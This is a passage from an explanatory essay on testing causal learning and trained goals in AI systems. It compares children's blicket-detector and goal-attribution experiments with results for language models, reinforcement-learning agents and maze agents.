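Their task with gears is more informative, because LaMDA could partly do it. It scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another, and 2.02 when two gears had to push each other. Children were equally willing to accept either arrangement if the evidence pointed to it. LaMDA seems to have relied on the kind of mechanism that is more common in text. The result covers only one model, from 2023 or earlier, and later models may not share the weakness.

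### ACRE in words

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) converted ACRE itself to text. The prompt says that some objects may contain a device that turns on a light, lists six observations, and asks for one of ACRE's three answers. It doesn't mention blickets or a detector. In a second version, numbers replace the descriptions of the objects and the light.

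The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 27.2% right with words and 51.2% with numbers, where guessing would give 33%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered both scores, to 21.4% and 39.4%. Any reply that isn't one of the permitted answers counts as wrong, so a model can score below the guessing rate, and the totals mix reasoning errors with format errors.

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 37.1% on the worded version, beating GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues calculate that always answering "on" would get 37.3% of ACRE's questions right, so GPT-2 may have done little more than that. Gendron and colleagues also found that the GPT models' correct answers on the worded version came disproportionately from backwards blocking questions. A model that answered "undetermined" too often would produce the same pattern. Testers should therefore publish how often a model gave each answer to each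 type of question, along with its accuracy.

A model can now also get the kind of practice that Aloe had. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers automatically, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning. One program generates ACRE problems in words, with instructions that explain what blickets are. Because the program can generate a practically unlimited number of these problems, a high score from a model trained on them would raise the same doubts as Aloe's.

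### A benchmark for very small models

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 tasks from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each task and then ten variants of it, which Dhole checked by hand. The benchmark is for "baby" language models, which learn from roughly the kind and amount of language that children hear. Dhole tested two small models with the GPT-2 design, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. Each model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, so neither could fail by replying in the wrong format.

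The smaller model answered seven of the eleven blicket questions correctly (63.64%), and the larger one answered eight (72.73%). Even if the questions were independent, seven out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 85%, and variants of one question are probably not independent. On a related task about causal structure, the smaller model did better, with nine correct answers to the larger model's two. These results don't show that more training text improves causal reasoning.

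The method of choosing an answer also leaves room for correlates. A model might prefer an option because of its wording or length, since longer options tend to have lower total probability. Dhole tried to keep the options similar in length but didn't strictly require it. A simple control would be to ask the same question with the evidence removed. If the model still picks the same option, its answer doesn't depend on the trials.

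### Testing current models

Dhole writes that most of these tasks are trivial for frontier models when put into words, but gives no scores. Dhole is probably right about accuracy, since a capable model should have no trouble with the four steps, but old scores can't confirm it. Accuracy on ACRE's questions also wouldn't show how a model's belief in B changes. Some newer work uses a different kind of task, in which the model chooses its own tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task of this kind.

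A tester can make the watching task in ACRE's text version more informative by making working objects rare, as in the earlier designs, and by asking for the probability that B would light the machine instead of offering "undetermined" as an answer. A Bayesian learner should give a lower probability after seeing A light the machine alone than it did after the joint trial. A model that has learned only to recognize which questions have no certain answer would have no basis for lowering its estimate.

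## Let the learner run its own tests

In the tasks so far, the tester picks the trials and sees only the learner's answers. Letting the learner choose trials too gives the tester more evidence, because each choice is evidence of what the learner is considering. Suppose a code model can submit snippets to an automatic grader before it says what earns "accept". If it submits the same buggy snippet with and without comments, it is probably checking whether comments matter. If it only fixes bugs between submissions, it either hasn't considered comments or has ruled them out. The model could give the same final answer after either set of tests.

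### Predicting an effect and producing it

A learner may expect one event to follow another without seeing the first as a way to bring about the second. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed children a block that slid along a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A toy plane wired to the base then lit up and spun. After several repetitions, the block touched the base but the plane stayed still. Sixteen of 18 toddlers (about two years old) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (about four) looked at the plane anyway, so both groups had learned to predict the effect.

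The experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Within a minute, 10 of the 16 preschoolers who had passed the first check pushed the block to the base, but none of the 16 toddlers did. When the experimenter demonstrated most of the movement, 14 toddlers completed it, but none of them then looked at the plane. Once the researchers had shown them that the block could start the toy, they all started it repeatedly, so they weren't bored with it.

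Small changes to the demonstration helped a great deal. Toddlers counted as succeeding if they moved the block and then looked at the plane. When they had seen a hand move the block, 13 of 16 succeeded. When the objects in the demonstration touched each other, 11 of 16 did. When the experimenter described the events in causal language, such as "make it go", 18 of 32 did, compared with 1 of 16 without such language.

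Testers should therefore score prediction and action separately. A code model might correctly predict that the grader will reject a snippet without comments, but fail to add comments when asked to get the snippet accepted. Before concluding that the model hasn't learned the causal relationship, the tester should try other wordings of the request.

A learner that produces the right effect may also not have learned its cause. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a task in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. The number on the right key matched the number of shapes on the box. The experimenters had told the children to match colours, which worked for only one box, and even the right key sometimes failed. Although 66% of the children opened all five boxes, only 15% then applied the number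 rule to new ones. The others could have opened the boxes by trying keys until one worked, so a tester who counted opened boxes would have overestimated what the children knew.

### Learning what kind of rule to expect

The tests a learner thinks worth running depend on the kinds of causal rule it thinks possible. Someone whose new speaker stays silent will check both the power cable and the play button, because she knows that appliances usually need both. A general belief like this about what kind of causal rule to expect is called an *overhypothesis*, and it guides learning of particular causes. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether people can learn an overhypothesis from a few trials. They compared the OR rule of the earlier experiments with a *conjunctive* (AND) rule, under which the machine works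 only when all its causes are present together.

Some participants had OR training (A+, B−, C+, AB+, AC+, BC+), and others had AND training (A−, B−, C−, AB−, AC+, BC−). In both cases A and C are the blickets. All participants then saw new objects on the same machine: D−, D−, D−, E−, DF+, DEF+, DF+. These trials are ambiguous because participants never saw F alone. Under an OR rule, F is a blicket and D is not, since D failed alone three times. Under an AND rule, D and F are both blickets, and E could be one too if the machine needs only two.

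The table shows the share of participants in the second experiment who called each object a blicket. Each group had either 25 children, mostly four and five years old, or 28 adults.

| | Children, OR training | Children, AND training | Adults, OR training | Adults, AND training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 32% | 92% | 11% | 25% |
| E | 28% | 68% | 11% | 11% |
| F | 80% | 88% | 82% | 71% |

The machine lit up on half the trials with D and half the trials with E, so counting successes can't explain why children chose D more often than E after AND training. An existing preference for AND rules can't explain it either, because only 42% of children with no training called D a blicket.

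The adults might have understood the rule but felt that "blicket" was the wrong word for an object that couldn't work alone. Lucas and colleagues checked this by asking which objects people would use to turn the machine on. After AND training, 20 of 25 children included D, compared with 9 of 28 adults. Adults showed the same reluctance when the researchers replaced the objects with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none of 27 blamed flower D.

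Lucas and colleagues explain the difference by what each group believed beforehand. An OR machine could produce the AND training trials only if it were unreliable, so a person who strongly expects an OR rule may prefer to believe that blickets sometimes fail. Their statistical model fits the adults' answers best if adults were nearly certain in advance that one blicket is enough, and the children's best if children thought a much wider range of rules plausible. The data would also fit if children had similar expectations to adults but were quicker to try out unlikely ideas. On either account, the adults' bias is probably useful in daily life, where a single cause is often enough, and it hurts them only when the rule is unusual.

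### What a test can rule out

To compare learners that choose different tests, a tester needs a measure of how informative each test was. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, count the hypotheses that fit the evidence before and after each test. The information gained, in bits, is

log₂(N before / N after).

With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of working objects, from none to all four. Each set can follow an OR rule or an AND rule, which makes 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits of uncertainty. (The calculations below assume that a machine with no working objects never lights up.)

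Suppose the learner puts A on the machine alone. The machine lights up under 9 of the 32 hypotheses, namely the eight OR rules that include A and the AND rule in which only A works. If it lights up, the learner gains log₂(32/9) = 1.83 bits. If it stays dark, 23 hypotheses remain and she gains only 0.48 bits. Testing A and B together is a better start, because 15 hypotheses predict light and 17 predict dark, so she gains about one bit either way.

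Now suppose A and B are the working objects. The learner either tests each object alone or tests all the objects except that one together. The table shows how many hypotheses remain after each of four tests.

| Object tested alone, or left out | OR rule, one object at a time | AND rule, one object at a time | OR rule, all but one | AND rule, all but one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 23 | 21 | 11 |
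| B | 4 | 18 | 16 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

A learner who tests one object at a time identifies an OR rule in four tests, but under an AND rule, the same four tests leave her with 13 hypotheses. If she then tries pairs in random order, she needs another 3.5 tests on average, for a total of 7.5. Samiei and colleagues found a similar gap in adults, who ran an average of 9.6 tests under an AND rule and 6.4 under an OR rule. They explain that under an OR rule, seeing one object work alone is close to conclusive, but under an AND rule, a learner who sees a pair work still doesn't know whether one of the two would have been enough.

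But the last two columns show that AND rules are not inherently harder. A learner who starts with a full machine and leaves out one object at a time identifies the AND rule in four tests and has trouble with the OR rule instead. AND rules take more tests because people and models usually start with single objects, which is efficient if they expect an OR rule. The order of a learner's tests is therefore evidence of its overhypothesis.

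### Children and reinforcement learners at the same detector

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an on-screen detector that both children and software agents can operate. They gave it to 85 children aged four and five. Each child first watched videos of two other detectors. For some, the videos showed that one followed an AND rule and the other an OR rule. For the rest, the videos left the rules unclear. Each child then explored a third detector with three new objects, two of which were blickets.

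Children who had seen examples of both rules gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets and the rule 71% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. Both groups usually lit the machine within half a minute and kept testing for a few more minutes. They ran about 12 tests on average under either rule, while an ideal learner choosing between AND and OR rules needs about four.

Some of the extra tests suggest that the children were considering other hypotheses. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, 18% tested the machine with nothing on it, and many repeated tests. These tests are wasteful if the rule must be AND or OR, but sensible if order might matter or the machine might be unreliable. A child may also repeat a test because she likes the light, so a repeat is weaker evidence of a hypothesis than a deliberate change of order. If a tester scores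 information gain against her own list of hypotheses, she will mark down a learner for checking a possibility she left out.

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents on a simplified version of the detector, with symbols in place of pictures. An agent could test combinations of objects, then had to say whether each object was a blicket. It earned 1 point for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one. Agents with memory learned to do well when training covered every possible rule, over up to 120,000 episodes. When the researchers held some rules out of training, no agent did well on them. The agents could soon tell AND machines from OR machines, but not which objects were the blickets.

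Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly memorised patterns. They add that training included only a handful of possible rules, which may have been too narrow for the agents to learn anything more general. The children had a much shorter introduction to the detector, but they already had years of experience of how things work.

Lack of exploration also held some systems back. One was a decision transformer, which learns from recordings of earlier play. It scored 0.16 out of 3 when trained on recordings of random play, which often moved on to the questions after very few tests. When the researchers forced 15 steps of exploration before the questions, it scored 2.37. Recordings from the trained agents were no better than recordings of plain random play.

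Kosoy and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for lighting the detector would learn to put every object on it, which works under both rules. Blickets and non-blickets would then always appear together, so the agent's own actions would confound its training data.

### Language models that choose their tests

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could move one object on or off the machine at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemma 3, all of which newer models have since superseded. The tested models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when the machine needed both blickets (an AND rule) than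 when either one was enough (an OR rule).

Eight objects give 512 hypotheses. Going by the progress scores that GX-Chen and colleagues report, GPT-4o had between one and two hypotheses left on average under an OR rule, but about 40 under an AND rule. An ideal explorer always got down to one, and took slightly fewer steps for AND rules (12.7) than for OR rules (14.6), so AND rules are no harder for a good explorer. But an explorer that moved at random had about 64 hypotheses left under AND and 30 under OR. Part of GPT-4o's gap between the two rules may therefore come from the game's set-up, in which most objects are off the machine at the start, and not from any belief the model holds.

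To test the models' reasoning separately from their exploration, the researchers gave them a record of the ideal explorer's tests. All of them did better on AND rules with this record than with a record of GPT-4o's tests, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. The others gave wrong answers even though the evidence allowed only one conclusion.

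GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models a text version of the trials of Lucas and colleagues. Even after AND training, most models, like adults but unlike four-year-olds, denied that the object in D's position was a blicket. The researchers suggest that models may pick up this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test that explanation. The models also explored less under OR rules, whereas children explored equally under both, and the researchers attribute this to the same bias. But a learner that starts with single objects needs fewer tests for an OR rule, so stopping sooner may just be efficient.

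Samiei and colleagues compared newer models with 306 adults, using four objects and the invented word "nexiom" in place of "blicket". A third of the adults ran their own tests, and another third watched a replay of someone else's. Six models played the same game 24 times under each rule. The table shows how many times a participant or model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
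|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that it did worse than the "top" human participants under AND rules, but they picked those participants for their perfect answers, so the comparison is not very informative. The 24 cases are six pairs of objects, each tested four times with the models' randomness setting at zero, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent cases would.

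Current systems don't necessarily share the weaker models' trouble with AND rules. In the tests by Alderete and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard AND and OR problem without special help. Alderete and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the rule would be one or the other, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues did not. This information may have helped substantially, since children who had seen examples of both rules were more than twice as likely to gather enough evidence.

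### Scoring the tests and the conclusion

Under AND rules, adults who watched a replay of someone else's tests identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had run the tests, even though both groups saw the same evidence. The last third of the adults proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's, and they scored only 12%. Planning tests isn't enough by itself, though these participants may also have been confused by results that didn't match their proposals.

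So a wrong answer can come from poor tests or from poor use of good ones. A tester can find out which by keeping a record of the learner's tests and asking:

1. Did the tests leave only one hypothesis?
2. Does the answer fit the results the learner saw?
3. Does a fresh copy of the learner reach the right answer when given a complete set of evidence?
4. Can the learner use its conclusion to produce the effect, and does it expect the effect to follow?

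The record can also help explain a wrong answer. Adults who solved the AND problem ran 11.2 tests on average. The average for all adults was 9.6, so those who failed must have averaged about six. A learner that tests one object at a time would still have around a dozen hypotheses left after six tests, so many of these people may have reasoned well from too little evidence.

### Prompts and scaffolds

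Several groups have tried to improve how existing models search. GX-Chen and colleagues asked the model to write up to 96 hypotheses as short programs. Ordinary code discarded any program that conflicted with the results so far, and the model then chose a step that could eliminate more. With enough hypotheses, the gap between AND and OR rules disappeared.

Listing hypotheses prevents a model from settling too early on the one it favours. But the prompt that requests the list also includes the information that the machine needs either one blicket or all of them, while the ordinary game mentions only "some hidden rule". Some of the improvement may come from that hint. A fair comparison would include the same sentence in the prompt that doesn't request a list.

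A long list of hypotheses may also matter less for stronger models. In a simulation of the task with boxes and keys, Qin and colleagues had language models write hypotheses as programs and revise the ones that failed. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran with ten programs at a time, but GPT-5.2 could complete the task with one.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current belief. It adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and learns little, while trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow.

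The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. With the plain prompt, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. With one, the model had to reverse some property of the last triple it tried. With the other, it had to find two complementary rules instead of one.

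Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but their detailed results show that those averages cover only the six versions with extended reasoning. The five versions without it started at 19%. The "opposites" prompt raised that figure to 25%, and the "two rules" prompt lowered it to 13%.

On blickets, the "opposites" prompt raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57% to 86%, but barely helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (41% to 43%). The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on tests they had chosen in the number game under the "opposites" prompt. Without the prompt, the trained models did better on blickets than they had before training, but not as well as untrained models given the prompt.

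To measure the bias, Jhaveri and colleagues divide the number of tests that contradict the model's current guess by the number that agree with it. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio is a poor substitute for information gain. Suppose a learner guesses that either A or B will light the machine, then tests A alone. This test agrees with her guess, but if the machine needs both, it will stay dark and she will learn that her guess was wrong. A test is useful if the remaining hypotheses predict different results, whether or not the learner expects a "yes". Extended reasoning also raised Qwen3-32B's success in the number game from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

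Noticing that the rule has changed is harder. Alderete and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 discover that a machine needed A and B together, then switched the rule without warning. In the hardest version, the new rule required C, D and E. The model gave the right final answer in 22 of the 30 runs (73%) in which it saw evidence of the new rule. In the other eight, it named all five objects, so it had noticed the change but had not worked out which objects were unnecessary.

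The researchers then added two kinds of *scaffold*, meaning software around the model that structures its work. The first has the model test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and check the answer in set stages, which raised accuracy in such runs to 94%. The second checks for signs that a rule has stopped working and prompts the model to investigate. Adding it brought accuracy to 95%, which is not a reliable improvement. However, it reduced the share of all runs in which the model answered after the switch but before seeing any evidence of it, from 28% with the stages alone to 6%.

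The monitor prompts another model to check whether a rule "worked consistently for several trials but then stopped working". Its designers therefore supplied the necessary overhypothesis, and the model only had to apply it. They also wrote monitors for machines that work only some of the time and for machines where the order of objects matters, but these did not reliably improve accuracy. The monitor usually detected that a machine was unreliable, but the model still couldn't tell a working object that had happened to fail from one that never worked. To find out what the model can discover for itself, a tester should run it without such help, and report any score obtained with help as a result for the whole system.

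## Test which goal training has instilled

A system can choose excellent tests for a new machine and still have a preference from its own training that those tests don't reveal. To find that preference, a tester needs a diagnostic trial on what the system learned in training, and can base its design on Amanda Woodward's 1998 study of infants.

### The toys change places

In Woodward's study, infants watched a hand reach again and again for one of two toys that sat side by side on a small stage. Suppose it was a ball on the left, with a bear on the right. When the infants had grown used to this, the experimenter swapped the toys, and the hand then did one of two things:

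| | Where the hand went | What it grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | Left | Ball |
| New toy | Left | Bear |
| New path | Right | Ball |

In each test event, the hand either reaches for a new toy along the old path or reaches for the old toy along a new path. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so their looking times show which feature they expected to stay the same. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy than when it took the new path. Five-month-olds did the same, though less strongly, and Woodward found the pattern again at six months.

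The infants weren't just keeping track of which toy something touched. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy, and six-month-olds did not show it when an inanimate object with finger-like parts grasped the toy.

In this experiment, the infant's looking time shows what she thinks someone else's goal is, not what she wants herself. To test an AI agent's own goal, the tester can keep the swap but put the agent in the place of the hand and record where it goes, instead of measuring looking times.

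The CoinRun test used half of this design, moving the coin but putting no other object in its old place. The full swap also detects an agent that will go to any object it sees. Such an agent would seem to be pursuing the coin if the level contained no other object, but it would often go to a second object placed where the coin used to be.

### The same scenes for infants and networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns Woodward's design and several related ones into short animations for both infants and machines. Simple shapes move around a grid, seen from above. In its version of the swap, eight videos show a shape going to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then trade places, and the shape goes either to the same object in its new place or to the old place, where the other object now is.

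The machines were three neural networks that learned to predict either the shape's next move or the next frame of the video. They trained on most of a set of 28,000 simpler episodes without surprising endings. Gandhi and colleagues measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error during a test video. They then counted how often this measure was higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

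The networks scored 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6% on the swap. A network that guessed at random would score about 50%, so the one that scored 26.3% must have been following some rule. It predicted that the shape would return to the same place. The other two usually predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was closer. Because their scores were near 50%, a tester who had considered only "object" and "place" would have concluded that they were guessing.

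The network can't determine from the eight videos whether the shape wants the object or the place, because the object is always in the same place. It could have learned the difference from training episodes in which a shape chose the same object in varied locations, but the objects in those episodes were right next to the shape. The network that relied on place had learned to predict these short moves but did not generalize from them when the objects were further away.

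Average scores on another task were misleading. In this task, a shape fetches a key to remove a barrier around its goal, and the observer should expect it to fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way. The networks averaged between 67% and 80%, but they scored about 99% when there was no barrier and only 47% to 63% when a barrier blocked the goal. A network that always expects shapes to go straight to their goals would produce this pattern.

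Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). The infants looked longer when the shape went to the new object, in a first experiment with 24 infants and a second with 48. The effect was modest, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.049. The infants also looked longer when a shape that had been taking efficient routes took an unnecessary detour.

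But the infants showed no reliable expectation on the other four tasks, including the one with the key. Stojnić and colleagues compared each network's surprise across all six tasks with the infants'. The typical error was between 0.30 and 0.49 for the networks, and 0.14 for a hypothetical observer that was never surprised. So the networks had the wrong expectations, but the infants' expectations were so weak that an observer with none matched them better.

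Newer models have done better. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer came closer to the infants' responses, although its errors still revealed problems. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) offers a Bayesian solution. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can work out another agent's goal, not which goal the model itself would pursue.

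### Forced choices for trained agents

To find out which goal training has instilled, the tester has to let the trained system act. Brown and Young did this with their maze agents, which had learned to find objects such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps. Copies of each then trained for another 3 million steps on a red or black goal, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages. Another 190 agents had some training with a distractor, an object that earned nothing.

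For the forced choices between two objects, the researchers ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither. Their scores for the objects, *s*, give the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Preferences that fit this formula are coherent, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. The agents could instead have behaved inconsistently, for example by going for crosses in one pairing and wandering about in the next. The scores correctly predicted about 90% of held-out choices, leaving out near-ties, which is good evidence that training had given the agents stable preferences.

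To find out which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects of a given colour or shape. Shapes usually mattered more than colours. The cross mattered most and black least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. So even within one kind of network, the stronger feature depends on which colour and shape are paired.

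Two-stage training produced some less obvious results:

- **Early values persisted.** An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross went for crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.
- **A shared feature grew stronger and held back new ones.** An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more. It valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone.
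- **Order mattered when the goals shared a feature.** Agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. Without a shared feature, reversing the order made no strong difference.

A tester who knew only the last stage of training would miss the preference for blue diamonds. Blue diamonds never appeared in that stage, so the agent could keep the preference and still earn full reward. The list of rival explanations should therefore include features that correlated with reward at any stage.

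### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the model, an object's value is

v = φ · S**w**.

Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape, and **w** is the list of ten numbers that training changes. S is a fixed table that determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

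The simulation adjusts **w** in small steps to raise p. It also includes a bonus, with weight τ, for leaving some randomness in the outcome, since real agents don't always reach their goals. Each step changes **w** in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ.

The changes stop when v reaches 1/τ. The best-fitting τ was 0.698, so training pushes the goal's value towards 1.43, at which point the agent reaches the goal about 81% of the time. For a two-stage history, the simulation starts the second stage with the numbers from the end of the first.

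This is very close to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Suppose S has no cross-effects, so that training on one feature never directly affects another. Each feature's value on the goal then changes in proportion to its salience and to 1/τ − v, where v is the total value of the features present. Here 1/τ corresponds to λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and v corresponds to ΣV. The factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast the values change.

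The table below shows the predictions of this simplified version, which uses each feature's salience from the fitted model, leaves out cross-effects, starts every value at zero and runs each stage until the values stop changing.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
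| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the two goals share no features, so the second stage does not change the values for blue and diamond. Under the model, this agent should value a blue diamond exactly as much as the red cross it has just spent 3 million steps pursuing. It should value a blue cross, which it has never seen, even more (0.83 + 0.95 = 1.78).

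In the third row, red already has a value of 0.81 when the second stage starts. The value of the red cross therefore has to rise by only 0.63 to reach 1.43, and the cross gets just part of that increase. This is blocking in its original form, in which a new cue gains little value because another cue already predicts the reward. Reversing the two stages, as in the last row, turns a mild preference for diamonds over crosses into a strong preference for crosses.

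The full model has 57 adjustable settings, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its errors with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table compares the full model with simpler ones on training histories that the researchers had not used to fit the settings.

| Model | Held-out histories | Two-stage histories, after fitting on one-stage | Histories with distractors, after fitting without |
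|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No cross-effects | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second column of figures is the most impressive, because the model predicted the effects of two-stage training from agents that had only had one goal. Its error was about half that of treating all outcomes as equally likely. Predictions based only on the last stage were clearly worse, so an agent's earlier goals matter. The order of the stages mattered much less overall. A tester who knows what a system was trained on, but not in what order, may still make useful predictions, though she should be wary where two stages shared a feature.

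Still, the held-out histories only recombine familiar colours and shapes, and they use the same kind of maze and network. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they can't say how much repeated runs of the same history would differ. They also note that the preference for shape reflects a known bias of convolutional networks. A tester with another kind of system would have to fit the saliences again.

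### An associative model of an agent's goals

In the blicket experiments, associative rules were the alternative explanation that had to be ruled out to show causal learning. Here, a similar rule predicts well what agents will pursue. This doesn't contradict the blicket experiments, because the maze tests measure the result of millions of small, error-driven adjustments, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes adjustments of that kind.

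The result doesn't show that the agents learned only by association, because a Bayesian learner would also give the cross less credit if it already knew that red objects earned rewards. To tell the two kinds of learning apart, a tester could start with agents that had trained on a red cross, then train some on a red diamond and others on a black diamond. A causal learner should come to doubt that the cross mattered after the red diamond, since red alone could explain all the rewards, but it would have less reason to after the black diamond. The simplified associative model leaves the cross at 0.95 in both cases.

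Brown and Young's collection includes this kind of agent. They report that values from the first stage persist whether or not the two goals share a feature. This is evidence against the learner dropping the cross completely, but the learner may still rely on it less.

Their ultimate aim is to understand how several stages of training shape the values of the most advanced AI systems. The two researchers call the wider programme *developmental cognitive interpretability*. It tries to explain a system's behaviour in new situations by describing its goals and preferences, and how those developed during training. It relies on four assumptions:

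1. The system's behaviour in new situations has some structure.
2. A few interpretable quantities, such as the value of each feature, capture that structure.
3. Knowledge of the training is enough to predict those quantities.
4. What researchers learn from some systems carries over to similar ones with other training histories.

The maze experiments support all four for maze agents. For language models, the researchers see some evidence for the first two, but nobody has directly demonstrated the others. They say they are most unsure whether the approach will scale to language models at all, and they plan to start with simple training in character traits.

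One obstacle to applying this method to conversations is that there is no set list of their features. In the maze, the researchers chose the ten colours and shapes themselves, and every goal combined two of them. In a conversation, the value of one feature may also depend on the others. A model might value bluntness in code reviews but not in condolences. Brown and Young tried a version of their model that included combinations of features. It predicted the maze agents' choices less well, but there is little reason to expect such combinations to matter in mazes with coloured shapes.

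### Make the outcome worthless

Swapping objects shows which feature an agent follows, but not whether it does so because of the outcome it expects. An agent that goes to the red cross in every maze may be pursuing the reward it expects there, or it may have learned to approach red crosses as a reflex. In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter waits until the agent has learned a behaviour, then makes its result less desirable and checks whether the behaviour declines.

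*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) traces the method to experiments with rats. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods aversive, away from the lever. In a final test, rats pressed less if the lever had produced the food that was now aversive. The lever produced nothing during this test, so the rats could not learn from pressing it that its outcome had become unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

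Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted this for young children in 2008. The children touched pictures on a screen to play clips from two cartoons, with a different picture for each. The experimenters then repeatedly showed them one cartoon until it lost its appeal. Finally, the children could touch either picture, but neither played anything. Two- to four-year-olds more often touched the picture for the other cartoon.

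The researchers also checked that repetition had made a cartoon less appealing. When the pictures did play clips, children from 18 months to four years preferred the cartoon they had seen less of. Without this check, the researchers could not rule out that a child who kept touching both pictures still liked both cartoons. The second cartoon controls for tiredness and boredom, which should reduce touching of both pictures.

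In 2011, Klossek and colleagues tested whether the way children learned the actions mattered. They divided 42 three- and four-year-olds into two equal groups. One group always saw both pictures and could choose between them, while the other saw one picture at a time. After both groups had watched about ten clips from each cartoon, the experimenters played three clips from one of the cartoons five times each. In a final minute, when touching the pictures did nothing, children who had been able to choose favoured the picture for the other cartoon, but those who had learned one action at a time did not.

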